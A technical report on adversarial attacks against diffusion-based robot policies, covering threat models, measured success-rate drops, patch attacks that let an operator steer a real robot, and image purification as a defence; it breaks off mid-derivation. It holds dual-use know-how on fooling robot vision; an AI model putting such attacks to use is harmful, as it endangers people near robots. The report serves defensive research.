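# Defending diffusion-based robot policies against adversarial attacks, and testing the defences on real robots

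## What is a diffusion policy, and how can its inputs be attacked?

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that uses camera images to guide it as it turns random noise into a sequence of actions. In robotics, a "policy" is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The method uses diffusion models, which are better known for generating images. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and reported an average relative improvement of 46.9 per cent over the best earlier method for each benchmark task. Many of the large models that now control general-purpose robots contain a component of the same kind.

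A diffusion policy depends heavily on its cameras, so anyone who can alter the images can change how the robot moves. An adversarial attack is an alteration, often too small for a person to notice, calculated to make the robot fail or move as the attacker wishes. Researchers have proposed several defences but have tried few of them on diffusion policies and even fewer on physical robots.

### Learning from demonstrations

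Diffusion policies learn by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, a computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and a neural network learns to reproduce the commands from the images. The network receives no reward and does no trial and error.

The running example is Can, a task from the simulated benchmark Robomimic. A robot arm has to pick up a soda can from a large bin and put it into a smaller one. The can starts in a different place in each rollout, or full attempt at the task. The standard training set holds 200 demonstrations by proficient operators. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate (the share of rollouts that end with the task completed) of 97 per cent for a diffusion policy on this task without any attack, in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*.

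The plainest form of behaviour cloning is regression. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|a_i-\pi_\theta(s_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments in all the demonstrations, $s_i$ is the observation at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the action the person took then, and $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the action the network outputs for the same observation.

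This works badly when a task has several good solutions. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and may first have to go round the block on the left or the right. If the left route is $-1$, the right route is $+1$, and half of the demonstrators took each, a prediction $x$ has an average squared error of $\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2=x^2+1$. This is smallest at $x=0$, which sends the robot straight into the block. Using absolute error does not help much, because every value between $-1$ and $+1$ then has the same average error. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) describes the same weakness in the simple regression outputs of larger robot models. These outputs tend towards the mean of the demonstrated actions, which the robot may be physically unable to carry out.

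Earlier remedies had their own problems. One was to sort the possible actions into bins and have the network choose among them, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of joints and directions to control. Another was to train a network to score every candidate action and then search for the best, but this training tends to be unstable. In the Push-T test of Chi and colleagues, two older methods favoured one route and a third did not consistently follow either, while the diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one within each rollout.

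### One decision, step by step

In the Can task, two cameras supply images of 84 by 84 pixels, one from in front of the bins and one from the arm's wrist. The policy takes the latest two images from each camera. Each camera has its own visual encoder, a neural network with a standard design called ResNet-18, which turns the images into a much shorter list of numbers called features. The encoders are trained together with the rest of the policy. The features and the arm's position readings together make up the observation $\mathbf{O}_t$ at time $t$.

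The policy then draws a sequence of future actions completely at random. This sequence, $\mathbf{A}_t^K$, is pure noise and would make the arm twitch uselessly. Over $K$ steps the policy cleans it up, with this update:

$$\hat{n}=\varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{O}_t,\mathbf{A}_t^k,k),\qquad \mathbf{A}_t^{k-1}=\alpha\left(\mathbf{A}_t^k-\gamma\,\hat{n}+z\right)$$

The index $k$ counts down from $K$ to 1, and $\mathbf{A}_t^k$ is the action sequence with the noise remaining at step $k$. The denoiser, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$, uses the observation, the current sequence and the step number to produce $\hat{n}$, its prediction of this noise. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much of the predicted noise the update subtracts. The term $z$ is a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, drawn independently for every number in the sequence, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, often slightly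 below 1 for stability. The settings $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule over the steps. In the Can task, $K$ is 100. The final output, $\mathbf{A}_t^0$, is a usable plan of movement.

To train the denoiser, one takes a demonstrated action sequence, spoils it with a known amount of noise and asks the network to say what the noise was:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}\left(\varepsilon^k,\ \varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{O}_t,\mathbf{A}_t^0+\varepsilon^k,k)\right)$$

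In this loss, $\mathbf{A}_t^0$ is the sequence that the demonstrator performed, $\varepsilon^k$ is random noise at the strength for a randomly chosen step $k$, and MSE is the mean squared error between the true noise and the predicted noise. Squared error caused the trouble with left and right, but it is harmless here because the denoiser also receives the partly denoised sequence. Once that sequence is nearer the left route than the right, the best prediction averages mostly over demonstrations that went left, and each further step moves the plan closer to the left route. Which route the plan takes depends on the random start and the noise added during denoising.

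Chi and colleagues also compare each update to a step downhill on a landscape whose valleys are the actions that demonstrators take in the given situation. The observation determines the shape of the landscape, so an attacker who alters the images changes the features computed from them, and the denoiser then descends into the wrong valley. The policy computes the features once per decision and uses them at every denoising step.

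The arm carries out the first 8 of the 16 actions in the finished plan, and then the policy takes new images and starts again from fresh noise. (A version of the policy built on a transformer, a different network design, plans 10 actions and also executes 8.) Executing several actions before replanning keeps the motion smooth, but executing too many makes the robot slow to react. Chi and colleagues found that 8 worked best for most of their tasks.

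Running 100 denoising steps for each decision is too slow for a physical robot, so Chi and colleagues used a faster sampling method that skips most of the steps in their real-robot trials. They report using 10 steps in the main text but 16 in the appendix. With 10 steps, each decision took about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

### Flow matching and vision-language-action models

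*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) defines flow matching as learning a velocity field. The network predicts the direction in which to move a noisy sequence so that it becomes a valid one, instead of predicting the noise. For a demonstrated sequence $\mathbf{A}$ and a noise sample $\epsilon$, the network receives the mixture $\tau\mathbf{A}+(1-\tau)\epsilon$ and learns to output $\mathbf{A}-\epsilon$. The robot's computer later follows these outputs from $\tau=0$ (all noise) to $\tau=1$ (a finished plan). *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) notes that flow matching and diffusion are equivalent under some technical conditions. In practice, flow matching usually needs fewer steps.

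Both methods appear in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions through a component called the action head. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attached a flow-matching head to a model pre-trained on images and text. It generates 50 actions at a time in 10 steps. The surveys and comparisons of 2026 classify the better-known models as follows.

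| Action head | How it produces actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Removes predicted noise over many steps | Octo, RDT-1B |
| Flow matching | Follows a learned direction from noise to a plan | π0, π0.5, GR00T |
| Direct regression | Outputs the whole plan in one pass | OpenVLA-OFT |
| Discrete tokens | Predicts coded actions much as a language model predicts words | Models with FAST action tokens |

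GR00T can appear under either of the first two headings. *Physical AI* (2026) lists GR00T N1 as a diffusion transformer, which is a type of network, and *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) classes GR00T as flow matching, which is a training method. *ActionCache* (2026) reports that flow-based models have become prominent among recent VLAs.

Whether evidence for a defence applies to diffusion policies depends partly on the action head used in the test. OpenVLA-OFT does no denoising, so protecting it doesn't show that a defence can counter the effect of altered images on a denoiser. A defence that only cleans the images might well work with other action heads, since they all have a visual encoder in front, but this needs to be tested.

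### What makes a perturbation adversarial

Kalra and colleagues trace the subject to work by Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues in 2013 and 2014, who found that tiny changes to a picture could drastically alter the output of an image classifier. For a robot policy one can state the attacker's problem in one line:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}\ \mathcal{L}\left(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),\,a\right)$$

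The observation $s$ is now a camera image, $\delta$ is the perturbation (an array of the same size as the image, added to it pixel by pixel), $a$ is the correct action, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how wrong the policy's output is. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $b$ is the limit on that change. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss on given images, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the perturbation in the direction that increases the loss and clips it to stay within the budget.

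*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) allowed every pixel in an image to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Kalra and colleagues mostly used a limit of 0.0625, about 16 levels, but a separate test went up to 0.125, at which the pattern becomes clearly visible. A success rate under attack therefore means little without this limit, because a defence that works at 0.03 may fail at 0.06.

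The damage comes from how the perturbation is calculated rather than from its size. In the Can task, calculated perturbations to the images cut the success rate from 92 per cent to 10 per cent or lower. When Chen and colleagues instead added random noise of the same maximum size, the rate fell only to 88 per cent, a difference of two rollouts in 50. Testing a defence only against random noise therefore gives little evidence that it can withstand an attack.

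The loss in the formula measures how wrong a prediction is at one moment, but the attacker wants the robot to fail its task, for example by dropping a can. A higher loss may not cause that failure. The policy takes new images after every few actions, so it may recover from an error, and some tasks can still succeed after a clumsy movement. The studies therefore count completed tasks over whole rollouts, either alongside errors in single predictions or instead of them.

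### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Attacks on robot policies differ mainly in what the attacker knows, where the change enters, how extensive it is, and when the attacker computes it.

Kalra and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the policy's parameters, which for the can-moving robot means an exact copy of its policy. This is plausible because many operators download a published model and run it unchanged. Both Chen and colleagues and Kalra and colleagues attacked policies that the inventors of the method had put online. A grey-box attacker knows that the robot runs a diffusion policy and knows its architecture, but lacks the parameters. This attacker would train a stand-in on demonstrations of the same task and hope that what fools the stand-in also fools the original. A black-box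 attacker does not even know the type of policy and computes the perturbation on a different type. The black-box tests of Kalra and colleagues were easier for the attacker than the name suggests, because every policy had the same encoder design, and the policy used to compute the perturbation did the same task as the policy under attack. An attacker may also know the defence, and an attack that exploits this knowledge is called an adaptive attack, which is the hardest test for any defence.

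The second distinction is between digital and physical attacks. A digital attack alters the image after the camera captures it. To attack the can-moving robot this way, someone would have to hack the camera, the computer that runs the policy, or the link between them. A physical attack alters the scene, for instance with a printed sheet on the floor of the bin. This takes no hacking, only a moment near the robot, but the printed pattern has to keep working while the wrist camera moves, the light changes and the arm covers part of the sheet.

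Some published attacks do not fit neatly into either the digital or the physical category. Chen and colleagues call their patches "physical", but the patches lay on a table inside a simulator. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a real wheeled robot, a small one, but inserted their patches into its camera stream by software. This is a digital attack on a real robot by the definitions above, and it is not evidence that a printed pattern would have the same effect. They name printed patches as future work.

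The third distinction is how much of the image the attack changes. A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly, which makes it hard to notice. In practice it needs digital access, because an attacker can't make such slight changes to every surface in a room. An adversarial patch is confined to one region and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Chen and colleagues used patches that cover around 5 per cent of the image. Yin and colleagues used patches that cover 25 per cent and could change each pixel by up to 0.25. In the Can task, a whole-image attack would subtly tint both camera streams, while a patch attack would place something like a sticker next to the can. The two attacks call for different defences, because a patch can potentially be found and cut out, whereas a faint change to the whole image cannot.

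Finally, an attacker can compute the change live or in advance. A live attack produces a new perturbation for each new set of images, which requires access to the image stream, a copy of the policy and enough computing power to finish in time. Chen and colleagues report that their method takes between one and two seconds per perturbation. A simulator can pause during the calculation, but a real robot keeps moving. The Push-T robot of Chi and colleagues executed six actions at ten per second, or 0.6 seconds of movement, before its next decision. An attack at the speed Chen and colleagues report would have been too slow, though faster hardware could make it quick enough. An attacker who works in advance can avoid this delay by using a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that raises the loss on average over a set of recorded situations. Attacking the can-moving robot this way would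 require some recorded images of the task, but no further calculation once the perturbation was in place. Yin and colleagues combined the two approaches by computing four patches beforehand, one for each direction of movement, and having a person switch between them with a keyboard while the robot ran.

That last attack also shows that attackers can have different aims. An untargeted attacker tries to cause any failure, such as a can never leaving the first bin, while a targeted one tries to cause a particular movement, such as the arm always swinging to the left, where a colleague may be standing. In all three studies, the attacker alters only the images and leaves the robot's own position readings intact, an assumption that some defences rely on.

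### Natural variation and poisoned data

Robots' camera images change every day without any attacker, for example when a cloud passes, somebody moves a lamp, or a hand gets in front of the lens. In tests on the real Push-T robot, Chi and colleagues waved a hand in front of the robot's front camera for three seconds, and they also shifted the block while the robot was working. The policy jittered but stayed on course when the hand was waved, and it corrected at once when the block moved. The researchers showed these tests in a separate episode and gave no success rates for them, so the results are encouraging but don't show how reliably the policy handles such disturbances.

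Resistance to such events is little evidence of resistance to attack. Natural changes mostly don't depend on the policy's weak points, and the relevant measure is the robot's average performance over the conditions it will meet. An attacker searches for the worst case within the budget. A shadow across the bins can change thousands of pixels by far more than 0.03 without making the robot drop the can, because the shadow does not target those weak points. Conversely, a policy that withstands every perturbation within the 0.03 budget may still fail when somebody switches off the light, because that changes the image by far more.

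In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the demonstrations or the training process, perhaps to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off the wrong behaviour later. In the can example, the attacker would slip a few doctored recordings in among the 200. Defending against poisoning means checking where data and models come from, which is outside the scope of this report. The report covers attackers who can change only the images that reach an already trained policy.

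## How much damage do attacks do, and why does denoising the actions not prevent it?

On most of the simulated tasks that researchers have tried, small changes to the camera images take a diffusion policy from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The policy's ability to turn pure noise into a sensible plan doesn't prevent this, because it denoises the actions and not the images that the attacker changes.

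### Attacks on released policies

In 2024, Chen and colleagues attacked 20 published diffusion policies on six simulated tasks: Push-T, Can, Lift (picking up a block), Square (fitting a square nut over a peg), Transport (two arms moving a hammer from one side to the other) and Tool Hang (assembling a small stand and hanging a tool on it). Four of the tasks have two sets of demonstrations, which makes ten sets. Each set has two policies trained on it, one with a convolutional network as its denoiser and one with a transformer. They ran each policy for 50 rollouts per attack, with a budget of 0.03.

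The table gives success rates in per cent for the policies that learned from proficient operators. The fixed perturbation is designed to cause any kind of failure, while the live one pushes the arm towards a single constant movement.

| Task | Denoiser | No attack | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | Live perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Transformer | 100 | 100 | 80 | 2 |
| Lift | Convolutional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
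| Can | Transformer | 92 | 88 | 10 | 0 |
| Can | Convolutional | 98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | Transformer | 92 | 82 | 4 | 0 |
| Square | Convolutional | 94 | 94 | 62 | 54 |
| Transport | Transformer | 86 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport | Convolutional | 88 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool Hang | Transformer | 86 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool Hang | Convolutional | 80 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

With only fifty rollouts, the figures are rough. When the measured rate is 54 per cent, the true rate could easily be 40 or 68, so the two attacks on the convolutional Square policy may be equally strong. The drops to zero are far too large to be chance. The convolutional Lift policy did not lose a single rollout to any whole-image attack, and that difference is also too large to be chance.

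The attacker's aim also matters. On Lift, the transformer policy still succeeded 62 per cent of the time under a live attack that only tried to make its predictions wrong, but just 2 per cent of the time under one that always pushed them in the same direction. A likely reason is that errors in varying directions partly cancel over a rollout, whereas a constant push adds up. Targeted attacks can also be fairly precise. With a budget of 0.06, Chen and colleagues brought the arm's planned positions in the Can task to within 5 centimetres of a point they had chosen.

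Their results with patches are less uniform. In the Can task, a calculated patch on the table cut the convolutional policy's success rate from 98 to 16 per cent and the transformer policy's from 92 to 44 per cent. With a patch of random noise, the rates were 90 and 94 per cent respectively. In Tool Hang, however, a random patch cut the transformer policy's success rate from 86 to 12 per cent, and a calculated one cut it to 2 per cent. Most of that damage came from the policy's weakness when an unfamiliar object is in the scene, rather than from the patch's adversarial design. The convolutional Lift policy again succeeded every time.

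These patch figures understate the danger. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, retested the released patches on diffusion policies, with 200 rollouts per condition, and measured success rates of 17.5 per cent on Can and 68 per cent on Square. Chen and colleagues reported similar rates, 16 and 72 per cent, for their convolutional policies. A better-optimised patch of the same kind cut Jiang's success rates to 2.5 and 47.5 per cent, so the released patch is a fairly easy test of a policy or defence.

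### Attackers who know less

All these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the policy's parameters. Kalra and colleagues also tested attackers who lack them, in a study that first appeared as *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025). They used only universal perturbations, applied to both cameras, with a budget of 0.0625, about twice that of Chen and colleagues. Each white-box figure comes from 150 rollouts, each grey-box figure from 60 and each black-box figure from 90, all in simulation.

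The perturbations in the black-box rows come from four other kinds of policy. Vanilla BC is plain regression. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of past observations and predicts a mixture of several likely actions. IBC scores candidate actions and picks the best, and VQ-BeT is a transformer that predicts actions as discrete codes. Each row shows how often the diffusion policy still completed the task.

| Perturbation computed on | Lift | Can | Square |
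|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| The same policy (white-box) | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| Another diffusion policy (grey-box) | 97 | 0 | 12 |
| Vanilla BC (black-box) | 100 | 31 | 93 |
| LSTM-GMM (black-box) | 100 | 61 | 89 |
| IBC (black-box) | 99 | 88 | 90 |
| VQ-BeT (black-box) | 100 | 50 | 87 |

Keeping the parameters secret from the attacker (a grey-box attack) protected the policy on Lift but made no difference on Can and little on Square. Keeping the type of policy secret helped more. On Square, the diffusion policy's success rate never fell below 87 per cent under perturbations computed on other types of policy. On Can, however, the perturbation computed on a plain regression policy still made about two-thirds of rollouts fail.

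Transfer works better in the opposite direction. Perturbations that Kalra and colleagues computed on a diffusion policy cut Vanilla BC's success rate to 1 per cent on Can and 4 per cent on Square, and LSTM-GMM's to 11 and 0 per cent. Random noise of the same size left Vanilla BC at 72 and 64 per cent and LSTM-GMM at 83 and 41 per cent. A diffusion policy seems to be a good source of perturbations for attacking other policies.

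Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between their two kinds of denoiser. In the Can task, a fixed perturbation made for the convolutional policy cut the transformer policy's success rate from 92 to 32 per cent, while the perturbation made for the transformer policy itself cut it to 46 per cent. The transformer policy's perturbation had less effect on the convolutional policy, whose success rate fell from 98 to 78 per cent. Patches had much the same effect on the transformer policy, which succeeded 42 per cent of the time with the convolutional policy's patch and 44 per cent with its own.

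Kalra and colleagues leave open whether attacks transfer between policies because of shared visual features, similar networks, similar training losses or the common task. Every policy used the same encoder design, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also give little evidence of how well an attack would transfer if the attacker's stand-in policy had a quite different encoder.

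### Steering a robot to a target of the attacker's choice

Yin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a robot do a different job, rather than just make it stop or drop something. Their four tasks were Push-T, a simulated delivery drone, a simulated robot moving through rooms and the small wheeled robot in a real corridor. Four researchers acted as operators, and each made ten attempts per task. The operator could see a target unknown to the policy and tried to steer the robot there by switching patches in its camera stream.

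They succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts on every task. Without interference, the policies completed all of the 10 or 20 trials of their original task. A result of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91 per cent, and the attempts were not fully independent because the same four people made them all, but the operators clearly had control. The policies used diffusion for Push-T and the drone and flow matching for the two navigation tasks, including the one on the real robot.

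The individual patches were much less reliable than the operators. Yin and colleagues tested them on 300 recorded situations per task and counted how often a patch moved the plan in the intended direction, which would happen about half the time by chance. The share was above 98 per cent on Push-T and the drone with every method of generating actions, but only 66 to 70 per cent in simulated navigation. On data from the real robot, it ranged from 75 per cent with diffusion to 97 per cent with flow matching. The operators compensated by watching the robot and correcting it. With a single patch held in place for 150 steps on Push-T, the robot drifted steadily off course, but an operator who could switch patches kept it close to the intended line.

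The attack did not require the policy to have learned the attacker's task. When Yin and colleagues moved the target in Push-T but changed nothing else in the images, the policy completed none of 40 rollouts, because all its demonstrations had led to the original target. The operator supplied the missing skill, and the policy contributed little more than smooth motion.

Steering the robot this way takes a conspicuous patch. On Push-T, operators could finish the task with a patch that covered a quarter of the image. With a patch covering 11 per cent, they could still push the robot in a chosen direction but had difficulty completing the task, and at 3 per cent they could not steer it.

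### Why denoising keeps the error

Diffusion models have a reputation for robustness that is partly deserved. Patil and colleagues point to earlier work in which placing a diffusion model in front of an image classifier made the classifier more robust. That model denoises the perturbed image, but a diffusion policy denoises actions, which don't contain the perturbation. The perturbation enters through the features, which the denoiser uses as if they described the scene accurately.

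A toy model shows the consequence. Suppose that an action is a single number, that the right value is 0, and that each denoising step removes a fraction $c$ of the distance between the current value and the value $m$ to which the features point:

$$A^{k-1}=A^k-c\,(A^k-m)+z$$

The random start $A^K$ and the fresh noise $z$ both have an average of zero. After $K$ steps, the average final action is

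$$\mathbb{E}[A^0]=m\left(1-(1-c)^K\right)$$

Without an attack, $m=0$ and the policy is right on average. If an attacker shifts $m$ to 10 centimetres and $c=\tfrac12$, the average error is 5 centimetres after one step, 8.75 after three and 9.99 after ten, so further steps bring the plan closer to the wrong action. The random terms scatter the results around this average but don't pull it back towards 0. A real denoiser is far more complicated and may have several good actions to choose from, but it has the same problem, because no step provides an undisturbed view of the scene.

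Measurements by Yin and colleagues fit this account. On Push-T, where the workspace is 512 pixels wide, a patch shifted the planned actions in the attacker's intended direction by 52 pixels with one denoising step, 140 with three, 146 with ten and 152 with twenty. They varied the number of steps used while computing the patch, so the test shows that a longer chain does not hinder the attacker. It doesn't directly show whether adding steps would defeat an existing patch. Their comparison of sampling methods is closer to a test of that. Patches moved the plan in the intended direction in 98.5 per cent of Push-T situations with 100 steps and fresh noise at each one, and in 99 per cent with a fast method that uses a handful of steps and no fresh noise. For the real robot's data, the figures were 75.5 and 74.5 per cent.

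The error seems to arise in the encoder. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 training images and measured how far the features moved when they added random noise, and how far when they added a calculated perturbation of the same maximum size:

$$d=\left\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $x$ the clean image and $\delta$ the change to it. The calculated perturbation moved the features much further than the noise did. Chen and colleagues compared the convolutional policies for Can, which the attack defeated, and Lift, which it did not, and concluded that successful attacks coincide with strongly disturbed features. This is a correlation from two policies whose encoders were trained separately, so their feature distances may not be comparable. The evidence would be stronger if the task succeeded when the denoiser received clean features during an attack.

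Jiang comes closer to such an experiment by training the encoder of a diffusion policy to react less to perturbations. In the Can task, this recovered 44 per cent of the success lost to the released patch, which suggests that a good part of the damage passes through the encoder. Against the better-optimised patch, it recovered only 7.3 per cent, although the encoder had become less sensitive.

Kalra and colleagues offer the same explanation for the universal perturbation. They suggest that the fixed change affects the whole denoising chain coherently and shifts the resulting actions consistently, but they did not test this interpretation of their results separately.

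### Does randomness give any protection?

There is a reasonable case that denoising the actions does protect against attacks. On Lift, the white-box attack of Kalra and colleagues left the diffusion policy with a success rate of 47 per cent, but cut Vanilla BC from 97 to 7 per cent and LSTM-GMM from 95 to 0. On Square, the black-box perturbations barely affected the diffusion policy but left LSTM-GMM at 4 per cent or less. Kalra and colleagues conclude that policies that refine an action repeatedly, including diffusion policy and IBC, resist attack better than policies that output it directly. They suspect that this is due to the randomness in choosing actions.

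Their figures support this only on Lift, the easy task. White-box attacks cut the diffusion policy's success rate to 0 per cent on Can and 1 per cent on Square, no better than plain regression. IBC drops only from 76 to 69 per cent on Lift, but even without an attack it completes just 2 per cent of Can rollouts and none in Square, so there are almost no successes for an attack to prevent. VQ-BeT fits the argument least well, because it involves no denoising yet still succeeded in 41 per cent of Lift rollouts under attack. That is indistinguishable from the diffusion policy's 47 per cent, since both figures varied by about 35 points between repetitions.

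Denoising alone also can't explain why the convolutional policy of Chen and colleagues withstood the live attack on Lift. Its success rate under attack was 100 per cent, while their transformer policy's was 2 per cent, even though both policies denoise their actions starting from random noise.

Another possible explanation is the length of the plan. In the first version of the study by Kalra and colleagues, Patil and colleagues ranked diffusion policy as the most robust of the five methods, but they attributed this to its planning many actions at once, since it became much easier to attack when they shortened the plan. Other kinds of action head can produce long plans too.

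The task itself probably explains much of the rest. A gripper can be slightly off and still lift a block, but a square nut has to line up with its peg. The margin is limited even on Lift, where Chen and colleagues' transformer policy succeeded in every rollout with an attack budget of 0.01, in 68 per cent with 0.03 and in 32 per cent with 0.05. Chen and colleagues also found that computing an attack through the full denoising chain is slow and gives a weaker result, but they obtained their much stronger attacks without doing so.

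Randomness may therefore weaken a perturbation that was made for another policy, or one that is small compared with what the task tolerates. There is no sign that it stops an attacker who knows the policy's parameters and is disrupting a demanding task.

### What a defence has to protect

A defence for a diffusion policy has to protect the route from the camera to the denoiser. It can clean the images before they reach the encoder, or make the encoder's features less sensitive to changes in the images. Adding denoising steps or drawing more random plans does not change that route.

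Even unaltered readings of the robot's own position do little to protect the policy from an attack on its images. When Yin and colleagues replaced the true position in Push-T with a fixed or random one during an attack, the effect of the patch changed by no more than 6 per cent, so the policy evidently relied on the images.

Protecting most decisions is not enough either. In one of Jiang's tests, the policy replanned after every two actions and averaged the overlapping plans. Attacking only two of every seven decisions still cut success on Can to 56 per cent. Blanking camera frames at the same rate, without an attack, cut it from 100 to 51 per cent. A large share of rollouts could therefore still fail if a cleaning step occasionally misses an image or finishes too late.

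If some of the changed images do get through, one might hope to notice this in the actions, for instance by checking whether successive plans agree. A perturbation that stays in place can defeat such a check. Suppose that two plans propose the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the same moment, and that the attack shifts both by $b$. Their difference is then

$$(a_1+b)-(a_2+b)=a_1-a_2$$

which is exactly what it was before the attack, however large $b$ is. Jiang proves the general version for a whole family of methods that combine or compare overlapping plans. Detecting a shift of this kind takes some other source of information, such as a camera that the attacker has not reached or a limit on where the arm may go.

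## Can a diffusion model clean the camera image before the policy uses it?

A diffusion model can clean an attacked camera image, but it must be separate from the policy, because the policy's own denoiser changes only the actions. Purification, or processing an image to remove an adversarial change, needs a model trained on images and placed between the camera and the policy's visual encoder.

In tests on image classifiers, purification stops nearly all attacks by people who don't know about the purifier, but far fewer by people who do. The original method takes about ten seconds per image, which is much too slow for a moving robot, but recent versions with only a few denoising steps may be fast enough. The evidence comes from classifiers and a software agent that shops on web pages, so it doesn't show how many robot rollouts a purifier would keep from failing.

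### How DiffPure works

The best-known purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds random noise to the attacked image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The network that uses the cleaned image does not need retraining. The purifier is trained only on clean images, so it does not depend on one type of attack.

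In the Can task, the purifier would have to process four images for every decision, the latest two from each camera. The noise stage is a single calculation:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, $\epsilon$ is an array of independent Gaussian noise, and $\beta_s$ is a small number that sets how much noise step $s$ adds. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows. A full schedule usually has 1,000 steps and leaves almost nothing of the image. DiffPure stops at a much earlier step, $t^*$. Nie and colleagues mostly set $t^*$ to 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and to 150 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories.

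The second stage goes back one step at a time. In its common discrete form, each step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

where $\varepsilon_\phi$ is the image denoiser's prediction of the noise, $z$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The update closely resembles the one that a diffusion policy applies to actions. The difference is that $\varepsilon_\phi$ learned from clean images, while the policy's denoiser learned from demonstrated movements.

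The defence depends heavily on $t^*$, which sets how much noise is added. If $t^*$ is too small, the denoiser returns the image almost unchanged, perturbation included. Raising it too far destroys details of the image, and the denoiser then has to generate replacements. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that as they increased $t^*$, accuracy under attack rose and then fell, while accuracy on clean images fell throughout.

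A classifier can still recognise a frog if the purifier slightly changes its toes, but a grasp depends more on the object's precise position. If the 84 pixels across an image span 84 centimetres of table, a purifier that redraws a can's edge one pixel to the left shifts the can's apparent position by a centimetre. The best noise level $t^*$ for a classifier may therefore be too high for a policy.

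Two theorems by Nie and colleagues describe this trade-off, but neither guarantees a clean image. The first shows that adding noise makes attacked images, taken as a whole, statistically more similar to clean ones. It doesn't give the amount of noise that a particular image needs. The second limits the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the true clean image $x$, with a probability that one can choose:

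$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+C_1\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}-1}+\frac{C_2}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$$

The first term is the length of the perturbation $\delta$. The constant $C_1$ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, and $C_2$ depends on how large the denoiser's output can become. The last two terms grow with the noise and the first does not shrink, so the limit is tightest with no purification. The theorem limits how badly a purifier can damage an image, but experiments are needed to show that it removes attacks.

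### Why the noise alone does not hide an attack

At first sight, the noise added during purification should hide a faint perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 21,168 values in an 84 by 84 colour image by 0.03, some up and some down, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a common schedule in which $\beta$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 of these steps, $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.897. Relative to the image, which the steps also fade, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per value on the same scale, more than five times the perturbation.

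This comparison of single pixels is misleading, because the perturbation is one coordinated pattern. If we treat the image as a point in a space with 21,168 dimensions, the perturbation moves it in a single direction by

$$0.03\sqrt{21{,}168}\approx 4.37$$

The noise is spread equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.17 along any one of them. The perturbation is about 26 standard deviations long in its own direction, so an encoder sensitive to that direction could still detect it easily. To match the perturbation there, the noise would need a standard deviation of 4.37 per value, more than four times the range from black to white. The schedule reaches this level after about 650 steps, when the image has faded to roughly a ninth of its original strength.

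The removal therefore has to come from what the denoiser has learned about clean images, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much it must contribute:

$$p(x\mid x_{t^*})\ \propto\ p(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_{t^*}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_{t^*})}\right)$$

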